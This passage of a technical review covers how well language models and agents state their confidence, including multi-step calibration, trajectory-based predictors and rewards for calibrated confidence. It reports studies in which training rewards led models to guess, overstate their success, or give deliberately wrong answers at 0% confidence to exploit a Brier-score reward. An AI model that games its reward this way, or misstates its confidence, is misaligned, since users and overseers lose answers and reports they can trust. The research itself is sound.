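The evidence best supports using stated confidence for ranking, though how strongly depends on the task. The AUROC was about 0.71 for Gemma on TriviaQA and for ChatGPT on conjectures, and between 0.51 and 0.64 for the coding agents, which stated their confidence before and after their work.

UALA's token-based score seems to reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on HotpotQA, which would help modestly in deciding when to search. GPT scored 0.58 after reviewing its own code. At that level, a threshold that accepts 90% of the right answers would also accept about 84% of the wrong ones, so asking the model for its confidence would hardly be worth the effort.

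The confidence estimate that best ranks successes above failures can also be the least accurate as a probability. For GPT, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after attempting each task produced the best AUROC (0.68) but also the worst ECE (0.44). The lead in AUROC may be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

With 300 labelled answers, half of them right, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03. That is precise enough to tell whether stated confidence is useful at all, and whether it is much worse than token probabilities or disagreement between samples, but not to choose between two prompts whose AUROCs differ by 0.02.

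### Reading the number as a probability

The evidence for trusting a model's stated confidence without correction is poor. The errors are large and vary in direction. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.5 overstated its success by 34 points after finishing coding tasks. A fixed rule, such as subtracting 30 points from the stated confidence, would reduce the second error but increase the first. The correction has to come from labelled examples of the agent's own task, unless someone has trained the model to state calibrated probabilities.

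An agent can appear better calibrated just because its accuracy has risen. If it predicts a 75% chance of success on every task, it will look calibrated once an improved version succeeds on 75% of them, even though its estimates are no more informative than before.

Even when successfully corrected, a model's confidence estimates may give a reviewer little help in choosing which changes to inspect. GPT's estimates after reviewing its code had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of the values that Platt scaling produced must lie fairly close to GPT's 35% success rate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* sensibly treats the stated number as one noisy observation among several.

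### Showing the number to a person

Miao and Ungar warn of a hypothetical doctor who reads "95% confident" beside a diagnosis from a model that is right only 40% of the time. None of these experiments measured how readers interpret a percentage or a confident sentence, so they show how often the number is wrong but not how much it misleads people.

Stated confidence still calls for caution, because a reader who sees a single answer has no labelled examples for correcting an inflated number. Confidence expressed in words also has to be interpreted. A researcher can define "almost certain" as a range of probabilities, but a user who has never seen the definition may assume a different range.

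Models also tend to give reasons for their stated confidence. In one example from Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewer gave a failed change 92% and called it "a correct and complete fix". The reviewer told to find bugs still gave it 85% and dismissed its own concerns as minor. A person reading either review would find reasons to agree with the number, but those reasons come from the same model that made the mistake.

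A builder with labelled data can show readers the agent's record instead of its stated confidence, for example that 37 of the last 100 answers given with 90% confidence were right. That frequency applies to new answers if the new questions resemble the old ones. A separate test, in which readers have to decide which answers to check, would be needed to find out whether people act on the record sensibly.

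## Confidence over tasks with many steps

An agent that takes 50 actions to finish a task can state a confidence for each one, but its user usually wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Even perfectly calibrated confidence in every step isn't enough to work this out, because the chance of success also depends on whether failures tend to occur in the same runs and whether the agent can repair them.

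### Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent succeeds at each step in 90% of runs and always states 90% confidence. Its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. If all ten steps have to succeed, the agent's chance of completing the task depends on how the failures are distributed:

- If failures are independent, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.
- If failures coincide, one run in ten fails at every step and the rest have no failures, so the chance is 90%. This could happen if the agent sometimes misunderstands the task at the start.
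- If failures never coincide, every run has exactly one failed step, because ten steps with a 10% failure rate add up to 100%. The chance is then 0%.

Lin and colleagues prove the same point with two steps that depend on a coin toss. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the task's chance of success only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an overall 0.9 chance of success. If the failures always coincide, the chance to multiply is 0.9 for the first step and 1 for the others. If they never coincide, it falls from 0.9 for the first step to 0.5 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth.

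They also derive how far this conditional chance, q_k, differs from the step's overall success rate, p_k:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

Here R_{k−1} is the chance that every step before step k succeeded, and ρ_k is the correlation between that event and success at step k. With p_k = 0.9 and ρ_k = 0.1, the difference is 0.01 if R_{k−1} is 0.9 and 0.04 if R_{k−1} is 0.35. A weak correlation therefore matters more late in a long task, when few runs are still free of failures.

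If early mistakes make later ones more likely, ρ_k is positive and multiplying the true success rates of the steps underestimates the success rate of the whole task. If an agent's multiplied confidence is far too high, the error must therefore have another cause, usually overconfidence in the individual steps. For example, an agent that states 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but succeeds at each only 80% of the time would predict an 81% chance of completing the task and complete it 41% of the time.

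Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four confidence values. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the error, while dependence between steps changed the result by only 0.048.

### When the agent can recover

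Multiplying step confidences doesn't give the chance of completing the task if the agent can repeat a failed step. Suppose each attempt at one of the ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, and failures are independent and do no lasting damage. With exactly ten attempts in total, the agent completes the task 35% of the time. One spare attempt raises this to 70%, and two raise it to 89%. The result depends on the number of attempts available, which the step confidence doesn't include.

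Lin and colleagues measured recovery in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. The game includes a planner that gives the number of steps left to the goal, and they counted a step as a mistake if it increased that number. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes and completed 51% of them. It made at least one mistake in 201 episodes, and the first came about a third of the way through on average. In 60% of these episodes the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed only 10% of them. Llama-3.1-8B had similar results.

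By these figures, Qwen completed about 20 episodes despite a mistake and failed nearly 70 without one. An episode can fail without a mistake because a step that makes no progress doesn't count as one. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures after recovery to the steps used to undo the damage. That is plausible, but difficult games may also cause both mistakes and failures.

The mistakes also tended to cluster in the same episodes. Multiplying the success rates of Qwen's first 20 steps predicts that 49% of episodes would have no mistakes in those steps, but 62% had none. Some of this clustering comes from differences in difficulty between games, but mistakes in repeated attempts at the same game were still slightly positively correlated.

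One way to avoid the problem is to count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. The product rule would then hold by definition. But nobody can observe during the run whether the task can still succeed, and estimating this is as hard as estimating the chance that the whole task will succeed.

### Confidence measured at checkpoints

A more direct method is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, then compare each estimate with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues pool these estimates and call their ECE the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It requires one label for each run but none for the individual steps.

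Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors in confidence, as it did when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps. At the first step, the agent's average confidence that it would succeed was 49%, and 66% of the runs succeeded. In the 15 runs that reached the sixth step, its average confidence was 45%, but only two succeeded. (Both confidence averages are recalculated from the reported gaps.) Confidence was almost the same at both steps, but most of the successful runs had finished before the sixth.

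The TC-ECE of 0.125 doesn't show this change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Correcting all the estimates with a single isotonic regression reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in the last steps almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average confidence minus the success rate at each step, along with the number of runs that reached that step.

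All four models tested were overconfident late in their runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly but was overconfident by about 25 percentage points early in its runs and 61 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, the two smaller models were overconfident about the task late in the run but underconfident about their individual steps, so correcting both kinds of confidence in the same direction would make one of them worse.

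### The step number as a baseline

An agent's confidence should predict success better than the step number alone. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with the step number as its only input. It learns, for example, that runs still going at step 40 usually fail. The table compares this regression with the agent's stated confidence in the task and with the product of its step confidences so far.

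| Agent and task | Predictor | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
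| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted outcomes better than stated confidence on every measure. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence ranked outcomes slightly better than the step number but gave worse probabilities, and neither difference was clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's stated confidence ranked outcomes clearly better than the step number but was far worse calibrated. The step number's AUROC for Gemini was 0.495 because most runs took about the same number of steps. Only the small models ran for up to 50 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how a frontier model's confidence behaves over that many steps.

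The step number alone gives every run at step 20 the same probability, so an operator can't use it to choose which of those runs to stop. Its AUROC is high because the comparison pools early and late checkpoints, and failed runs contribute more of the late ones. Llama's average confidence rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, which would push its pooled AUROC below 0.5 even if its confidence ranked runs fairly well at any given step. Calculating AUROC separately at each step would show whether the agent's confidence adds any information beyond the step number.

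Labelled runs can correct the calibration of confidence estimates, but they don't make the estimates better at ranking runs. On HotpotQA, with 25 labelled runs, isotonic regression and the step-number model each had a lower TC-ECE than the raw stated confidence in about three quarters of repeated splits. With 200, they almost always did, but AUROC, which measures ranking, did not improve. For Llama in ALFWorld, isotonic regression reduced TC-ECE to less than 0.001 by giving almost every checkpoint the average success rate, so the estimates were useless for choosing between runs.

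### Predicting success from the record of a run

Better ranking requires better information than one stated number. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which predicts success from the token probabilities of the whole run without changing the agent's weights. It calculates 48 features in four groups:

- 19 describe how confidence changes between steps, such as the average change and the largest drop.
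- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much the token probabilities vary within a step.
- 5 describe the run's structure, such as the number of steps and the tokens per step.

A logistic regression then computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b), where the x values are the features. This is Platt scaling with 48 scores instead of one. A penalty on large weights keeps the regression from fitting noise in a small dataset. The version that usually worked best also sets many weights to zero, keeping 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the dataset.

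Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight datasets. They used 500 runs for most of them, 448 for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 165 for GAIA (a test of general assistants that use several tools). With five-fold cross-validation, each predictor learned from at most about 400 runs, or 132 for GAIA. A language model checked the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The table gives results for three datasets. HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, contains questions that are difficult even for experts.

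| Dataset | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last-step token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last-step token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
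| HLE | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last-step token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The huge improvement in ECE on HLE is probably due in large part to the choice of baseline. For an agent that fails most of its tasks, Platt scaling of the same token probabilities would have been a fairer comparison, because temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. The AUROCs on HLE differ little. The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are more convincing because ranking improved too.

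HTC may also predict partly from length. Its five structure features alone reached an AUROC of 0.783 on seven datasets combined, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Both figures overstate performance, because a predictor can score well on mixed datasets by recognising which dataset a run came from. HTC's formula for entropy within a step also resembles UALA's, so it may partly measure the number of tokens.

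With 100 to 400 labelled SimpleQA runs, HTC had a lower average error than neural networks and other more flexible predictors, and its results varied much less. On GAIA, it reached an ECE of 0.142 and an AUROC of 0.686 when trained on only 132 runs per fold. A general version trained on about 3,400 runs from the seven other datasets had a slightly better ECE on GAIA (0.118) but a worse AUROC (0.647). A small number of runs from the agent's own task can therefore be more useful for ranking than thousands from other datasets.

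Moving a predictor to a new task tends to damage its calibration more than its ranking. HTC trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as a version trained on HotpotQA itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and applied it to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, the same as with direct training, but its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Platt scaling with a small set of labels from the new task could correct the probabilities. The method is less reliable when the tasks have little in common. When HTC was trained on SimpleQA and applied to GPQA, its AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629.

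HTC needs token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide. The experiments used completed runs, including their last step and total length, so they show that HTC can help decide whether to accept a finished result, but not how early it could warn that a run is failing.

### Reading the model's internal state

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) replaces token probabilities with the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes before choosing each token. The paper tests two predictors on coding agents limited to ten turns.

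Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) uses 28 features that describe how the internal state moves during a run. One measures how directly the state moves from start to finish. The Action Representation Probe (ARP) averages the states at the end of each action in a run and reduces the average to 64 numbers. A logistic regression then predicts success from these numbers, and Platt scaling corrects its probabilities. The average leaves out the state at the final submit command, so the probe can't predict success just from how the run ended.

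Mammen and colleagues compared both predictors with HTC and with the average token probability after a Platt-style correction. They used three open-weight models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 database tasks and 971 Python tasks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Predictor | Bash | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
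| HTC | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| LTD | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ARP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

HTC ranked runs better than the average token probability did in all nine combinations of model and task. This supports the original HTC results, using a fairer baseline and program tests instead of a language model as the judge. ARP did better than HTC in eight of the nine combinations. LTD was no better than HTC on average, so ARP's advantage seems to come from what the internal state contains at each action rather than from how that state changes.

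ARP did worse than HTC only with DeepSeek on Bash, where there were 200 tasks and only about 45 successes. Each AUROC on Bash has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better with so little data. ARP's advantage is clearer on the larger datasets, but part of it may come from recognising easy tasks. Many of the database questions share a database, so a predictor could learn which databases are difficult without detecting anything wrong in a particular run.

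ARP adds less than 0.05 milliseconds of computation per action, since the model produces the internal states anyway. It requires access to those states, which in practice means an open-weight model. ARP could run before each action takes effect, but the reported results use averages over completed runs.

HTC and ARP therefore need a few hundred labelled runs, about as many examples as UALA's calibration set. Each label takes more work to get, because the agent has to finish a whole task and someone has to check the result. But the predictor learns from failures as well as successes, whereas fine-tuning on successful trajectories discards the failures. Fine-tuning would change the agent's token probabilities and internal states, so the builder would then have to collect new runs and refit the predictor.

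### Passing doubts forward

A second paper led by Jiaxin Zhang, the first author of the HTC paper, uses confidence to change what the agent does during a run. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a method called AUQ that requires no training:

1. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of any doubts.
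2. The confidence and explanation stay in the agent's context, so later steps can take them into account.
3. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent discards the action and writes three new proposals that address the doubts in its explanation.
4. AUQ adds up the confidence values of matching proposals, divides by three and picks the action with the highest score.
5. If the best score is still below the threshold, the agent repeats the reflection with its full history instead of only the recent steps.

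Suppose an agent looking for an apple makes three proposals. Two are to open the fridge, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and one is to open a drawer, with confidence 0.95. The fridge scores (0.9 + 0.7)/3 = 0.53 and the drawer scores 0.95/3 = 0.32, so the agent provisionally chooses the fridge. But the threshold is usually at least 0.8, so the agent repeats the reflection with its full history before acting. At that threshold, any disagreement among the three proposals has this effect, because two matching proposals can score at most 0.67.

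The researchers choose the threshold on validation tasks, so AUQ still benefits from some labelled examples. A larger concern is that the agent reflects only when its confidence falls below the threshold. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the average confidence at the step with the first mistake was about 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have missed many of those mistakes. AUQ can also do harm, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' test of tool-use decisions.

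AUQ improved calibration in the original experiments. On ALFWorld, the ECE of the agent's final confidence fell from 0.306 with ReAct to 0.174. Keeping doubts in the context without triggering reflection lowered it further, to 0.109. This is evidence that an agent's written doubts influence its later confidence. However, a lower ECE doesn't show that the agent's confidence is better at separating successful runs from failed ones.

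### Last, average or lowest confidence

Several methods can turn step confidences into one score for a run. If an agent states confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, the last is 0.95, the mean is 0.81 and the lowest is 0.5. The AUQ experiments compared all three methods. Each cell in the table gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

| Task and agent | Last | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 0.306 / 0.258 | 0.286 / 0.272 | 0.255 / 0.236 |
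| ALFWorld, AUQ | 0.174 / 0.218 | 0.162 / 0.198 | 0.093 / 0.176 |
| WebShop, ReAct | 0.335 / 0.288 | 0.342 / 0.305 | 0.329 / 0.298 |
| WebShop, AUQ | 0.188 / 0.242 | 0.215 / 0.236 | 0.210 / 0.235 |

The lowest step confidence was the best score for a run on ALFWorld, but no score was clearly best on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The ALFWorld result is weaker evidence than it seems that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step. The lowest value is never higher than the mean or the last value, so using it reduces overconfidence. It also tends to fall as a run gets longer, because each extra step may have a lower confidence. Long runs usually fail on ALFWorld, so this tendency would help even if no step was weaker than the others.

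For token probabilities, too, neither the last step nor the whole-run average is consistently better. In the HTC experiments, the last step's average token probability ranked runs better than the whole-run average on HLE (AUROC 0.604 against 0.551), worse on GPQA (0.614 against 0.649) and about equally well on SimpleQA. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested averages over whole conversations in τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers. GPT-4.1's mean stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.685 on telecom tasks but only 0.575 on retail tasks. For Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, the AUROC was 0.580 on telecom and 0.523 on retail.

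Oh and colleagues also explain why an average may not suit an agent that can gather information. A flight-booking agent may be very unsure at first because it doesn't know the travel dates, then become sure after asking the customer. Scoring this run by its lowest confidence would penalise it for a doubt the agent had resolved, while scoring it by its last confidence would not. But if the agent had guessed the dates and booked a ticket it couldn't cancel, the early doubt would still matter, and the last confidence might not reflect it.

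Someone with a few hundred labelled runs can combine these scores instead of choosing one in advance, by fitting a logistic regression to the last, mean and lowest confidence and the number of steps. This regression has five parameters instead of HTC's 49, and it works with models that don't provide token probabilities. It should rank the outcomes of held-out runs better than the number of steps alone does. If it doesn't, the agent's stated confidence isn't adding useful information.

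## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Platt scaling and similar corrections adjust a confidence score after the model has produced it, so they can't make an uninformative score informative. Fine-tuning can change how the model produces the score. It can also make the score worse, because most fine-tuning rewards or imitates right answers regardless of how confident the model was in them.

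### What ordinary fine-tuning does to confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model says it is 40% or 100% sure. The reward also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance gets 0.

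Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what this does to Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs to read, so the model didn't have to search. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. If all of the error was overconfidence, the average stated confidence rose from about 93% to 100%, and ECE fell only because the model got more questions right. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

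Two other models showed less harm on the same six sets, with ECE staying at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rising from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore don't always damage calibration, but they don't improve it.

The effect also depends on the agent's tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* reports Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence on questions it got wrong in every version of the experiment. On HotpotQA, confidence rose from 0.911 when a prompt told the model to use a search tool to 0.967 after reinforcement learning with that tool. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model had a code interpreter instead, and its confidence fell from 0.913 to 0.890, which is still far too high for answers that were all wrong. The researchers suggest that code can fail visibly, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

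The effect of supervised fine-tuning on calibration is harder to establish when the training set is a few hundred trajectories. The FireAct experiments measured accuracy, robustness and cost, but not calibration. There is some reason to expect overconfidence, because the training set contains only successful trajectories and so has no examples where low confidence would have been right. The loss also trains the model to assign higher probabilities to the teacher's words, and those probabilities may rise on wrong answers too.

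One experiment by Damani and colleagues comes close to testing this. Before training a model on mathematics with their own confidence reward, they fine-tuned it on 500 worked solutions, each with a written analysis of what might be wrong. On other subjects, ECE was 0.18 with this first stage and 0.25 without it, but accuracy was also lower, at 43.8% compared with 50.9%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. Accuracy on mathematics was almost unchanged, so a small supervised set can cause damage that a test on the training subject would miss. The examples were about doubt, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary trajectories would affect calibration.

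### A reward for calibrated confidence

Suppose the model states a confidence c in an answer that has a true chance p of being right, and Y is 1 if it turns out right and 0 if not. Let the reward be 1 − (c − Y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score of that answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p, and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

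The stated confidence c affects the average reward only through the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.76 for stating 60%, 0.75 for stating 50% and 0.64 for stating 95%. Calculating the reward for a single attempt doesn't require knowing p, because that reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The formula gives the average over many such answers, and training moves the model towards whatever gives the highest average reward.

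Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. Squaring the difference is essential. If the reward were 1 − |c − Y|, a model that is right 60% of the time would earn an average of 0.52 by stating 60% and 0.60 by stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

If the model also chooses its answer, it can maximize the squared reward by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence. This earns 1, whereas a calibrated model with a 0.6 chance of being correct earns 0.76 on average. Damani and colleagues confirmed this by training a model on the Brier score alone, which left it perfectly calibrated but with zero accuracy.

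Their remedy, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the usual point for a right answer:

R = Y − (c − Y)²

When c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An absurd answer now earns 0, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

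This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, so an answer that is unlikely to be right can have a lower expected reward than a deliberately wrong one. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 10% confidence, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9 = −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. In a test where the model had to predict draws from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five, accuracy fell to zero when training used the logarithmic score, compared with 34.4% for the Brier score. On HotpotQA, where more answers are likely to be right, accuracy was only a few points lower with the logarithmic score.

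### A thousand graded answers in 2024

An earlier method avoids the loophole by keeping the answers fixed. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected answers from a model, graded them as right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA to predict the grade. They used one set of weights to answer questions and another to estimate the chance that an answer is right, so training the estimator can't affect accuracy.

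Fine-tuning with LoRA gave better confidence estimates than asking the model for its confidence or training a small network on the unchanged model's internal state. The tests used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a version of MMLU without answer options.

The paper says that 1,000 graded examples are enough to beat the simpler methods. The main experiments used about 20,000, and the smallest run used 200. Calibration and ranking kept improving with more examples, though the gains were smaller after about 5,000. The researchers held out another 2,000 examples for temperature scaling, and the main ECE results include that step. If the small runs used it too, a run with 1,000 training examples needed 3,000 labels in total. The training examples came from 16 existing datasets, so someone with one narrow task might need fewer.

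An added penalty kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. Average ECE was 10.8% with the penalty and 29.9% without it, while AUROC hardly changed (71.6% and 70.2%). Supervised training on correctness can therefore produce a model that ranks answers reasonably well but gives badly wrong probabilities.

The estimates remained reliable on subjects almost absent from the training data, and fairly reliable when the question format changed. They also worked across models. Mistral 7B predicted whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Anyone whose agent runs on a commercial model can therefore train a separate open-weight model to judge its answers.

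It also raises doubt about what the estimator learns. The researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the question could help predict the grade. An estimator trained on this data did about as well as the small network, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Part of the usual estimator's skill therefore comes from recognising hard questions rather than bad answers.

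In a preliminary study, 181 participants relied more on high-confidence answers when the confidence scores came from a trained estimator, and mostly ignored randomly generated scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

### Training answers and confidence together

RLCR trains one model to reason, answer, write an analysis of what could be wrong, and then state its confidence. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each training question. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing.

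The table compares RLCR with ways of getting a confidence score from the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The separate classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on graded answers. The last two columns are averages over the six other question sets.

| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
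| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, so training for calibration reduced accuracy little, if at all. This is the clearest evidence that a builder doesn't have to choose between fine-tuning and calibration, because a single training run raised accuracy by 22 points over the original model and nearly eliminated the calibration error.

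But on HotpotQA, the answer's token probabilities, which require no confidence training, separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR did. Their ECE was 0.36, but Platt scaling can repair that kind of error with a few hundred labels. Damani and colleagues didn't test that correction, so the table overstates what RLCR adds for someone with a single task. The case for RLCR is stronger on new kinds of questions, where its AUROC was well above that of the other methods. Its ECE there was still 0.21, equivalent to a model stating 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time.

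The improvement was smaller with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. RLCR reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.34 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to only 0.58.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of doubt. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09 and cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write the analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

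### When a search agent stops trying

*The Confidence Dichotomy* applied RLCR to agents with a search tool, using training questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. With Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, ordinary reinforcement learning gave 43.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.528. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.091 but also reduced accuracy to 22.3%.

Damani and colleagues prove that the most accurate answer earns the highest reward, but their proof assumes that confidence is already calibrated, which it isn't during training. Suppose an agent is right 15% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Its average reward is −0.54, and the quickest improvement is to state 0% every time, which raises the reward to 0. A right answer then earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so the agent has no incentive to look for right answers.

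Giving the Brier term less weight removes this trap. With a weight of 1/3, a right answer stated at 0% confidence still earns 2/3. The researchers tested this and a reward of their own, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR):

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²]
- a wrong answer earns −β₂c²

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, MSCR can be rewritten as (1 + β)Y − β(c − Y)², which is the weighted version with a weight of β/(1 + β) on the Brier term, multiplied by a constant. With β = 0.5, the weight is exactly 1/3. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the expected reward is no longer highest at c = p. With β₂ twice β₁, for example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest expected reward by stating 43% confidence. The important change is therefore the lower weight on calibration, which a builder could also get from the simpler weighted version.

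| Model and questions | Ordinary training: accuracy | ECE | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | MSCR: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1% | 0.528 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 45.5% | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 0.699 | 24.3% | 0.148 | 29.2% | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1% | 0.363 | 65.2% | 0.221 | 69.3% | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 54.8% | 0.424 | 48.7% | 0.330 | 56.8% | 0.326 |
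| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7% | 0.452 | 28.5% | 0.115 | 45.5% | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 46.6% | 0.408 | 36.6% | 0.184 | 45.9% | 0.269 |

MSCR keeps accuracy and roughly halves the error in several rows, but its probabilities are still poor. For each of these six combinations, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have had a better Brier score than MSCR (0.207 against 0.289 for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA). On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training, MSCR beat the constant with all three models, and its ECE was between 0.11 and 0.19.

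The evaluation of MSCR used temperature scaling as a baseline but fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to labelled answers, so it doesn't show whether MSCR gives better probabilities than fitted temperature scaling would. MSCR did improve how well confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, raising AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA from 0.599 to 0.688.

The agents were trained with a stored copy of Wikipedia and then tested with live web search. Their accuracy stayed within a point of what ordinary training achieved, and their calibration was better. The same reward also helped an agent that solves mathematics problems with code. Its ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the 2024 AIME competition problems. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

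### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

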